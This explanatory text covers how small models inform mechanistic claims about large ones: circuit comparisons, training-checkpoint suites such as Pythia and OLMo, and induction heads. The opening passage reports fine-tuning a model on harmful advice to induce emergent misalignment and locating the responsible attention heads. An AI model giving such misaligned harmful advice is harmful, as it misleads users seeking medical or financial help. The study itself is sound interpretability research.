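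Interventions also need a control, since damaging almost any part of a network can change its behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters: one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless sports recommendations. They ranked the attention heads in each copy by how much they contributed to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five in all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

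| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. In another test, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one copy into another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. This is stronger evidence than a shared location, because two models could use the same head for different purposes.

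The transplant was possible because the copies had the same architecture and starting weights. A large model has more layers, more heads and longer vectors than a small one, so its heads do not correspond to the small model's by position. Researchers have to match the heads by what each one does.

### The same order of events

Researchers can also compare how the two models develop during training. For example, attention logits grew early in training in both Wortsman and colleagues' small transformers and the large vision transformer. Timing is most useful for ruling out explanations, because an explanation is wrong if its supposed cause appears only after the effect.

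Whether two models learn things in the same order is less conclusive. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on several tasks, including working out the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in succession. They concluded that every network used a general version of the trigonometric method, in which it converted the inputs to matrices, multiplied them and read off the answer. But even networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets. Networks that learned the same sets could learn them in different orders. A mismatch in order between one small model and one large model may therefore be chance, and only repeated runs can show how much the order normally varies.

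Across 50 runs, the networks consistently learned first whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps, which is the simplest of the available sets. Networks that otherwise work quite differently may all learn easy things first, so learning in order of difficulty is poor evidence that two networks share a mechanism.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks follow the same principles, from strong universality, in which they learn the same components. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. If this holds more generally, researchers can use small models to learn what kind of mechanism to look for in a large model, but not exactly which components it will have.

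### The same internal mechanism

Comparing mechanisms directly seems to be the most decisive test, but experts can disagree about whether two mechanisms are the same. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures to add modulo 59 and also analysed the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released.

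In both kinds of network, each neuron in the layer after attention received one wave that depended on the first input plus one that depended on the second. If a clock network's attention layer had already added the angles, these neurons would have received values that depended on the sum of the two inputs. The neurons' inputs formed a disc in both kinds of network, the shape that comes from averaging points on a circle. Networks that kept the two inputs separate until this layer formed a doughnut shape, so the method could detect a difference. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

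Zhong and colleagues mostly compared the networks' outputs and how these respond to changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared what reaches the neurons, so both teams' measurements can be correct. The original conclusion that attention settings select between two distinct algorithms is now doubtful, though the networks still differ in measurable ways.

Anyone who claims that a small and a large model share a mechanism also has to say at what level of description, because the answer depends on it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) see both methods as versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when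 divided by 13. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the circles together single one out. They compare the abstract algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

Even at a fixed level, a network may have more than one valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections). They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own, and each had 536 valid interpretations on average. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one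 network on several tasks reduced the number, so the problem might be less severe in models that have to use their capacity efficiently.

Evidence from language models is mixed on whether structurally different circuits do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that they do in models from the Pythia family with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also obtained different circuits by varying reasonable choices in the analysis, but these were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative groups were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

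If a small and a large model each have dozens of valid circuits for the same behavior, a researcher who searches both is likely to find two that look alike, so a match is weak evidence that the models share a mechanism. A stricter procedure is to specify the mechanism from the small model alone, then test it in the large model alongside rival mechanisms.

He and colleagues registered 223 claims in advance, each stating that a given number of attention heads suffices for a task. They tested these claims in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them, using up to 45,000 interventions per claim. Confirming that a set of heads suffices takes one working example. To show that no single head or pair of heads suffices, the team had to test every pair in the model, which took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Showing that a large model has a certain mechanism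 is therefore much easier than showing that it has no simpler one.

### A quantitative prediction

Researchers can also use a small model to predict a number, then measure that number in the large one. Wortsman and colleagues did this when they predicted a training failure. A match is less likely to be luck when the prediction is made in advance than when the two results are compared after both are known. Simon and colleagues think that a mature theory of deep learning should make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check.

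But a correct prediction may come from extending a trend whose cause nobody knows. Wortsman and colleagues' curve would have given the same prediction whatever was making the attention logits grow. A prediction supports a particular cause only if rival causes would lead to a different one.

Failed predictions can be ambiguous too. Simon and colleagues expect even a good theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, so when a toy model and a large model behave differently, the toy model may be outside the range where the theory applies.

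### A series of intermediate cases

Liu uses "interpolation" to mean building intermediate cases between the toy model and the real one. If the two behave differently, the behaviour must change somewhere between them, and the point where it changes shows which ingredient is responsible. Liu advises changing one feature at a time and avoiding large jumps.

The student with the diffusion model replaced the photographs and the network at once, so nobody could tell which change caused the measurement to stop working. The student could instead change only the data, by keeping the network and using just ten images. If the effect then behaves differently, the data are responsible; otherwise, the student can simplify the network next.

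Another of Liu's students could not reproduce an oddity from real data in a simple artificial dataset, even after making it more complex. The real data turned out to have an adjustable setting that could simplify them, so the student could start with the real data instead.

Zhong and colleagues built a continuous path between their two networks. They mixed the usual attention weights *M* with a matrix *J* of constant weights:

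$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

Attention is constant at *α* = 0 and normal at *α* = 1. As *α* increased, the networks switched abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like on the two continuous measures, although all of them had perfect accuracy. The switch came at a higher value of *α* in wider networks, so near that point, making a network wider could change how it works without changing its answers. A series of models of increasing size is therefore convincing only if researchers track signs of the mechanism at each size, as well as the behaviour.

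Only about a third of the one-layer networks in this series arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. The main comparison left out the rest, and the team did not work out what methods those networks used.

Researchers have also begun to extend the addition task towards realistic data. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to add numbers presented as images. In the simplest version, where each number always has the same image, the model represented the images as waves and combined them with the same trigonometric identities. This extends the finding to a new architecture and a new kind of input, though the images are still very different from ordinary photographs.

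### Which conclusions need which test

Matching measurements are the weakest evidence that an effect has the same cause in two models. Events happening in the same order in both models add a little, and matching responses to interventions add more, especially when the interventions act on the proposed cause. A confirmed prediction is stronger still if rival explanations imply a different result. An unbroken series of intermediate cases is stronger than a single prediction if researchers track the mechanism throughout. The evidence is strongest when researchers specify a mechanism from the small model, confirm it by intervening in the large one, and test rival explanations too.

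Many useful conclusions need less than this:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The effect also occurs in small models | The same measurement in well-tuned models, checked at several cut-offs |
| A proposed cause is wrong | The effect appears before the supposed cause, or persists after its removal |
| A remedy works in the large model | The same intervention in the large model, even if the cause is unknown |
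| The effect will appear at a certain size | A confirmed prediction for a larger model, trusted only for sizes not far beyond it |
| One difference between the models explains why they behave differently | Intermediate cases that change only that feature |
| Both models use the same mechanism | The same mechanism at a stated level of description, confirmed by interventions in both |

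## Families of models released in many sizes with their training checkpoints

A *model suite* is a set of models in several sizes that one developer trained in the same way and released with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can compare two sizes after the same amount of training, or one model at two points in training, without training anything themselves. Models in a suite serve much better as intermediate cases between a small model and a large one than models from different developers, which usually differ in too many ways.

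Checkpoints also help researchers distinguish the parts of a network that do a job from parts left over from training. The researcher Naomi Saphra gives an example in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential.

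### Pythia

The best-known suite is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It has models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained every size on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order. They also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

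Each training step used about 2.1 million tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps. The team saved the weights before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every 1,000 steps. This makes 154 checkpoints per model, compared with at most 30 in the earlier suites they surveyed. From step 1,000 on, the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so only two fall in the period when induction heads form, roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens into training.

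Because the data order is public, researchers can also rerun part of training with one change. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% and the last 21% of training after changing most masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones, which lowered the models' scores on a test of gender bias. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) combines existing checkpoints with new 31-million-parameter models trained on Pythia's shuffled data.

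Some effects depend on both model size and training time. After about 65,000 steps, the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to answer questions more accurately when the terms in them were more common in the training data. Smaller models mostly showed no such link. Testing only the finished models would have shown the difference between sizes but not when it arose. However, the larger models were all trained on the same text at the same step, so something in the text used around that step could have set the timing.

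The Pythia models also differ in more than size. The learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, fewer than the 24 in the 410-million-parameter model. An effect that changes abruptly between those two models might depend on depth rather than parameter count.

### Telling an effect of size from chance

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and how the training program shuffles the data. The more that runs with different seeds vary, the more of them a comparison between two sizes requires. If runs at each size vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and researchers average *n* runs per size, the standard error of the difference between two sizes is:

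$$\text{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points in the test accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models. With that much variation and one run per size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Ten runs per size would reduce the standard error to 0.9 points and make the same gap convincing.

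The 154 checkpoints of one Pythia model share their starting weights and data order, so they count as a single run and cannot replace extra runs. Averaging the last few checkpoints evens out fluctuations from step to step but does not remove the differences between runs.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. They kept Pythia's hyperparameters and its 300 billion tokens. Accuracy was similar across seeds, with two exceptions, both at 410 million parameters. In those two runs the loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly. A team with a single run at each size could easily have drawn one of them and concluded that models become unstable at 410 million parameters.

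Models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance and actually agree on 62.5%, kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.5. The team found a kappa of about 0.5 between runs with different seeds for most of training. A small and a large model with a kappa of 0.5 would therefore differ no more than two runs of the same model.

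Other properties were steadier. The team trained simple classifiers to read grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' hidden states. Three measures of how this information developed had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 across the five sizes. In the smallest models, but not the 410-million-parameter ones, accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The team attributes the drop to a known limit of small models, whose vectors are too narrow for the output matrix. Someone who studied only the smallest models might mistake it for a normal stage of training.

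### Suites since Pythia

Newer suites vary more than model size. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes and 3 seeds. Only the largest size has three complete runs per dataset, because the team stopped the extra runs early at the other sizes. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer sizes and eight datasets, but includes models trained on up to a trillion tokens.

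The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released the most complete records of larger models. Its OLMo series began in 2024, and OLMo 2 followed with four sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with all intermediate checkpoints. Training proceeded in stages: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and a final stage on long documents. Ai2 also compared the 7-billion-parameter model with Olmo Hybrid, which is the same size but replaces some attention layers. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens.

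The newest suite, from 30 November 2026, extends this design to smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five hybrid models in which only a fifth of the layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent and carry forward a running summary instead of attending to every earlier token. A trend fitted to the average test scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

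| Suite | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Runs per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model | 1 for each of 2 datasets |
| PolyPythias (2025) | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion | 154 per run | 10 |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1 to 32 billion | about 4 to 6.6 trillion for 7 billion parameters and up | thousands | 1 |
| DataDecide (2025) | 4 million to 1 billion | up to 100 billion | more than 30,000 in total | 3 for each of 25 datasets, many partial |
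| open-sci-ref (2025) | 130 million to 1.7 billion | up to 1 trillion | throughout training | several datasets |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion | all stages | 1 |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 423 billion to 5.07 trillion | 1,707 in total | 1 |

In DataDecide and Olmicro, larger models also train on more tokens, as is usual in practice, so the finished models differ in both size and amount of training. Olmicro's trend shows that scores are predictable when both increase together, but not how much of the improvement comes from size alone.

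Repeated runs are rare above a billion parameters because they are expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that developing their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, in which a Google team repeated the first two training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from scratch and matched the original on held-out tests. The team used different software and processors, so the match is good evidence that the recipe is reproducible, but one repetition gives little information about how much results normally vary between seeds.

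### Whether circuits persist with size and training

Researchers can use these suites to track mechanisms, as well as scores, across model sizes and training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout their 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks, one of which was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each task, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted everything else.

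The attention heads that copy the correct name emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size examined for them, during or just before the models learned the task. Larger models did not always learn faster. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, which the team tested only on behaviour, learned to pick the right name at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

The roles of individual attention heads were less stable than task performance. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task well. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function as another head took it over. A researcher who had analysed only one checkpoint could have identified the right kind of head but picked one that did not keep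 the role.

To find out whether the method itself had changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the steps of the name task in the finished 160-million-parameter model. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information on, and a third group copies the remaining name or lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, the team then compared the effect of disabling the expected heads with the effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step. The expected heads generally accounted for over 50% of the full effect, and over 70% for the final step, both throughout later training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the smallest model that could do the task lacked a type of head that the larger ones used to detect repeated names.

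This is close to the stricter procedure described earlier, because the team took the steps from a small model and tested them in larger ones. But all the models came from one family and were trained on the same data in the same order, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could allow a wider range of methods.

Circuits also contained more components in larger models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across the tasks. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 attention heads and the 160-million-parameter one has 144, so the larger model may spread the same job across more heads without using a more complicated method. The number of components also depends on the 80% cut-off.

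### Whether different models learn in the same order

Comparing several suites can show whether a pattern depends on one dataset. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360, another open project. One LLM360 model was trained mainly on code and another on ordinary language. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" combines changing the verb form with capitalizing the word.

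They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the order across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. Models usually learned a combined task after its parts. The families were trained on different data, so a shared data order cannot explain the agreement.

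However, this result depends on the cut-off for counting a task as learned. When the team set the cut-off at a fraction of each model's own best score, the order was no longer consistent. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place, so two models automatically agreed on tasks that were too hard for both. The consistent order may therefore reflect how difficult the tasks are more than when models begin to learn them.

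### Whether small models can choose training data

K2-Horizon's developers did not trust the scores of small models when choosing their training data. Magnusson and colleagues measured how often relying on such scores would lead to the wrong choice. They ranked their 25 datasets by the test accuracy of models with 150 million parameters and compared this with the ranking from models with 1 billion. About 80% of the pairwise comparisons agreed, so the smaller models put roughly 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better decisions for the same compute.

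A continuous measurement helped, as it did in the comparison of clock and pizza networks. Small models often fail to rank the correct answer first, but data that raises the probability they give it may still be better for large models. Using these probabilities, the team correctly predicted more than 80% of the comparisons on several tests with 0.01% of the compute needed for the larger models. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly useful until the models were as large as the target. The largest models in these results had 1 billion parameters, and a wrong choice at that size wastes far less compute than it would in a commercial model.

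### Effects that suites cannot follow

These families do not include models large enough to show an effect that appears only at the largest sizes. The newsletter Interconnects recommends Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the largest Olmo 3 model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open family with intermediate checkpoints, describes fully open models as increasingly rare and less capable than models released only as weights.

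Models in older suites also lack many abilities that researchers want to explain. Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model trained on about a twentieth as many tokens as Olmo 3 and scores at chance on MMLU. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean forum's summary of the new suite, the Pythia model solves fewer than 5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, so researchers cannot use its checkpoints to study how reliable mathematical reasoning develops. They also cannot study how models learn to use a 50,000-token document, because Pythia models can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Simpler effects are easier to study. Attention sinks, for example, are present even in Pythia's 14-million-parameter model.

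Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, with checkpoints from every major stage, but it comes in only one size, with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are used per token. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) studied how these networks develop using 43 checkpoints from one family, seven from a second and six from a third. That is far too few to separate the effects of size and training time in the way Pythia allows.

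Checkpoints also don't always show what caused a change. Most suites release the weights but not the gradients that changed them. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore substitutes the difference between successive Pythia checkpoints, which for most of training combines 1,000 updates. The learning rate also changes during training. In PolyPythias, the speed at which hidden states changed roughly followed the learning rate, so a slowdown late in training may come from the schedule rather than from anything the model has finished learning. These model families are also poorly suited to studying the training failures described earlier, because their developers chose settings meant to work.

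Few suites cover post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. These usually include fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pythia has none of these stages, and Olmicro's release contains only pretrained models. OLMo 2 does cover them, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists its checkpoints from successive post-training stages at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Checkpoints from within a stage are scarcer. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found only seven released checkpoints for the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, including the finished model.

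Even complete post-training records would not contain examples of emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, because both require special fine-tuning data. Researchers who want to watch either effect develop have to fine-tune a model themselves and save checkpoints during training.

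## Induction heads: from in-context learning in GPT-3 to two-layer transformers and back

Pythia's early checkpoints are valuable partly because they cover the period when induction heads form. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

Researchers discovered these heads while trying to explain in-context learning, which became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3. If a prompt contained a few English words with their French translations, for example, GPT-3 could often translate the next word. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Elhage and colleagues reported induction heads in their two-layer models in December 2021. Three months later, a team at Anthropic that included some of the same researchers reported them in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

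### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Suppose that a two-layer model reads the tokens A, B, C and A again, after a special token that marks the start of the text. B followed A the first time, so B is a good guess for what comes next. The model makes this guess in three steps:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current token's vector. It writes in separate directions, so B's vector now records both that this token is B and that A came before it.
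2. An *induction head* in the second layer computes its query from the current token, the final A. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position represents A and matches the query.
3. The induction head's values hold each token's own identity. The head therefore copies B into the final token's vector, which raises the logit for B.

In simplified form, the induction head's score for attending from token *i* to an earlier token *j* is:

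$$\text{score}_{ij}=s\;e(t_i)\cdot e(t_{j-1})$$

Here *e*(*t*) is the vector that represents token *t*, and *s* sets the strength of a match. The important part is the subscript *j* − 1, because the head compares the current token with the one *before* the token it might attend to. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, B receives 97% of the attention:

| Token | What its key represents | Score | Attention weight |
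|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

A one-layer model cannot do this. Its keys depend only on each token and its position, so nothing in B's key records that A came before it. The model can only learn fixed associations between particular tokens, for example that "mind" often follows "in" if "keep" appeared earlier. Even these associations are crude, because a single head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

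An induction head works for any tokens, even ones that never appeared together in training. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary knowledge of language is useless. The induction heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that was about to come next.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how complete the explanation is in other two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention scores with idealized ones and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attention only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution, and also allowing matches on two successive tokens raised this to about 75%, which left about a quarter unexplained even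 in a tiny model.

### Looking for the same heads in large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that heads of this kind account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without feed-forward layers, and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The six full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, not counting embeddings.

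The team could not trace the mechanism through the weights of models with feed-forward layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and must raise the logit of the token it attends to. This definition also covers heads that do this through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, for example, the team saw signs of heads that look up the position of the earlier copy and then move one place forward.

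They also had to choose a measure of in-context learning. GPT-3's developers had focused on few-shot learning, which means doing a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much better a model predicts text when it has more of it to go on:

$$\text{token-loss difference}=L_{50}-L_{500}$$

*L*<sub>50</sub> and *L*<sub>500</sub> are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. In every model with at least two layers, the difference between them rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

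Induction heads formed in the same short period, which the team called a phase change. It came after 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through their training. The loss curve had a visible bump at that point. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

This timing is suggestive, but other changes could have happened in the same period. Larger models have room for many kinds of head that build on earlier heads, and all of these might form together. The team therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In the new version, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

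$$k'_j=a\,k_j+(1-a)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of *a*, between 0 and 1. When *a* is 0, B's key is the key of the A before it, so one head can do what otherwise takes two. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. One-layer models had evidently failed to acquire it without the change because they lacked access to the previous token.

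The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing one head from one checkpoint. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads. The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models, because the compute required grows faster than model size, and offered examples instead. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a passage. Another matched phrases with the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal in "January bird" and "April fish", and placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that fit the pattern.

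Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

### Why and when the heads form

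Researchers next used small models to find out what makes a network learn this mechanism. Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to classify images after seeing a few labelled examples. A network could use the examples in its context or store the link between images and labels in its weights. According to the summary in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), networks relied more on context and learned less in their weights when images of a class came in clusters, when images within a class varied more, and when labels were not fixed. Only a skewed distribution, with a few common labels and many rare ones, led to both kinds of learning. Ordinary text is both clustered and skewed, since a character's name may appear often in one book and in no other.

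Edelman and colleagues (2024) replaced text with Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. They kept changing the probabilities, so a network had to estimate them from its context. Suppose it has read A B A B A C A. The networks went through three stages of prediction:

| Stage | Method | Prediction after the last A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treat all symbols as equally likely | A, B and C: 1/3 each |
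| 2 | Count the symbols in the context | A: 4/7, B: 2/7, C: 1/7 |
| 3 | Count what has followed A | B: 2/3, C: 1/3 |

Induction heads appear in the third stage, and attend to every token that has followed an A.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the course of training mathematically. Their network reads *N* pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to give its label. It has two attention layers with one head each, and 28*D*² parameters, where *D* is the number of entries in an item's vector. With 100 entries, that makes 280,000 parameters. The team proved that under certain assumptions training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments, just three of these mattered:

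- *α* makes the first head attend from each label to its item.
- *β* makes the second head attend from the repeated item to the matching label.
- *γ* makes the output layer report the label that the second head retrieved.

They develop in reverse order. Before training, each head passes on an average of everything in the context. This average contains a trace of the correct label, about 1/*N* in strength, which is enough for *γ* to start growing. The signal for *β* has to pass through two such averages, so its strength is only about 1/*N*². Once *β* and *γ* are in place, *α* gets a strong signal and grows quickly. The total time is therefore proportional to *N*² when *N* is large, so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form.

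The proof that there are 19 dimensions assumes that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the whole data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction. The result about time also assumes that only the three parameters can change and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Still, the weights after ordinary training had the predicted structure, and the head formed only slightly faster when training was restricted to the three parameters.

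*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) explains why the change is so abrupt. It analyses a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token, the job of the first head in the pair. With softmax, the best solution jumps from attending to everything equally to attending to the previous token once the amount of training data passes a threshold, about 300 sequences in the paper's example. Without softmax, the copying pattern develops gradually.

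Aoyama and colleagues returned to ordinary text. They trained mainly two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens each, and added larger models, including Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. Two settings were enough to predict when induction heads begin to form:

$$N_{\text{tokens}}=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

*B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or 390 steps. The rise begins at this point, before the heads reach full strength. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

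According to this formula, doubling the length of each sequence reduces the number of training steps needed by about a third, although the number of tokens needed rises by 30%. Muşat and colleagues' network, by contrast, needs more steps when the context is longer. This is probably because a longer context in the item-label task mainly adds wrong answers to choose from, while in ordinary text it also gives the network more tokens per step and more repeated pairs of words. Aoyama and colleagues explain a similar conflict with another retrieval study in this way. The toy task can isolate a real effect even if pretraining shows the opposite trend, because other effects are larger in pretraining.

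Repetition was essential for induction heads to form. The team generated text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. If the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, no matter how often tokens recurred.

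### Few-shot learning depends more on other heads

Induction heads don't fully explain few-shot learning. If the prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", an induction head can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because it isn't in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) found a mechanism that could handle such cases. Some attention heads produce a *function vector*, which represents the task, such as naming a country's capital.

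To find these function-vector heads, researchers record a head's average output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If this raises the probability of the correct answer from 5% to 20%, the head scores 0.15. Researchers add up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get the function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also describes adding this vector to a prompt with no examples to test whether the model does the task.

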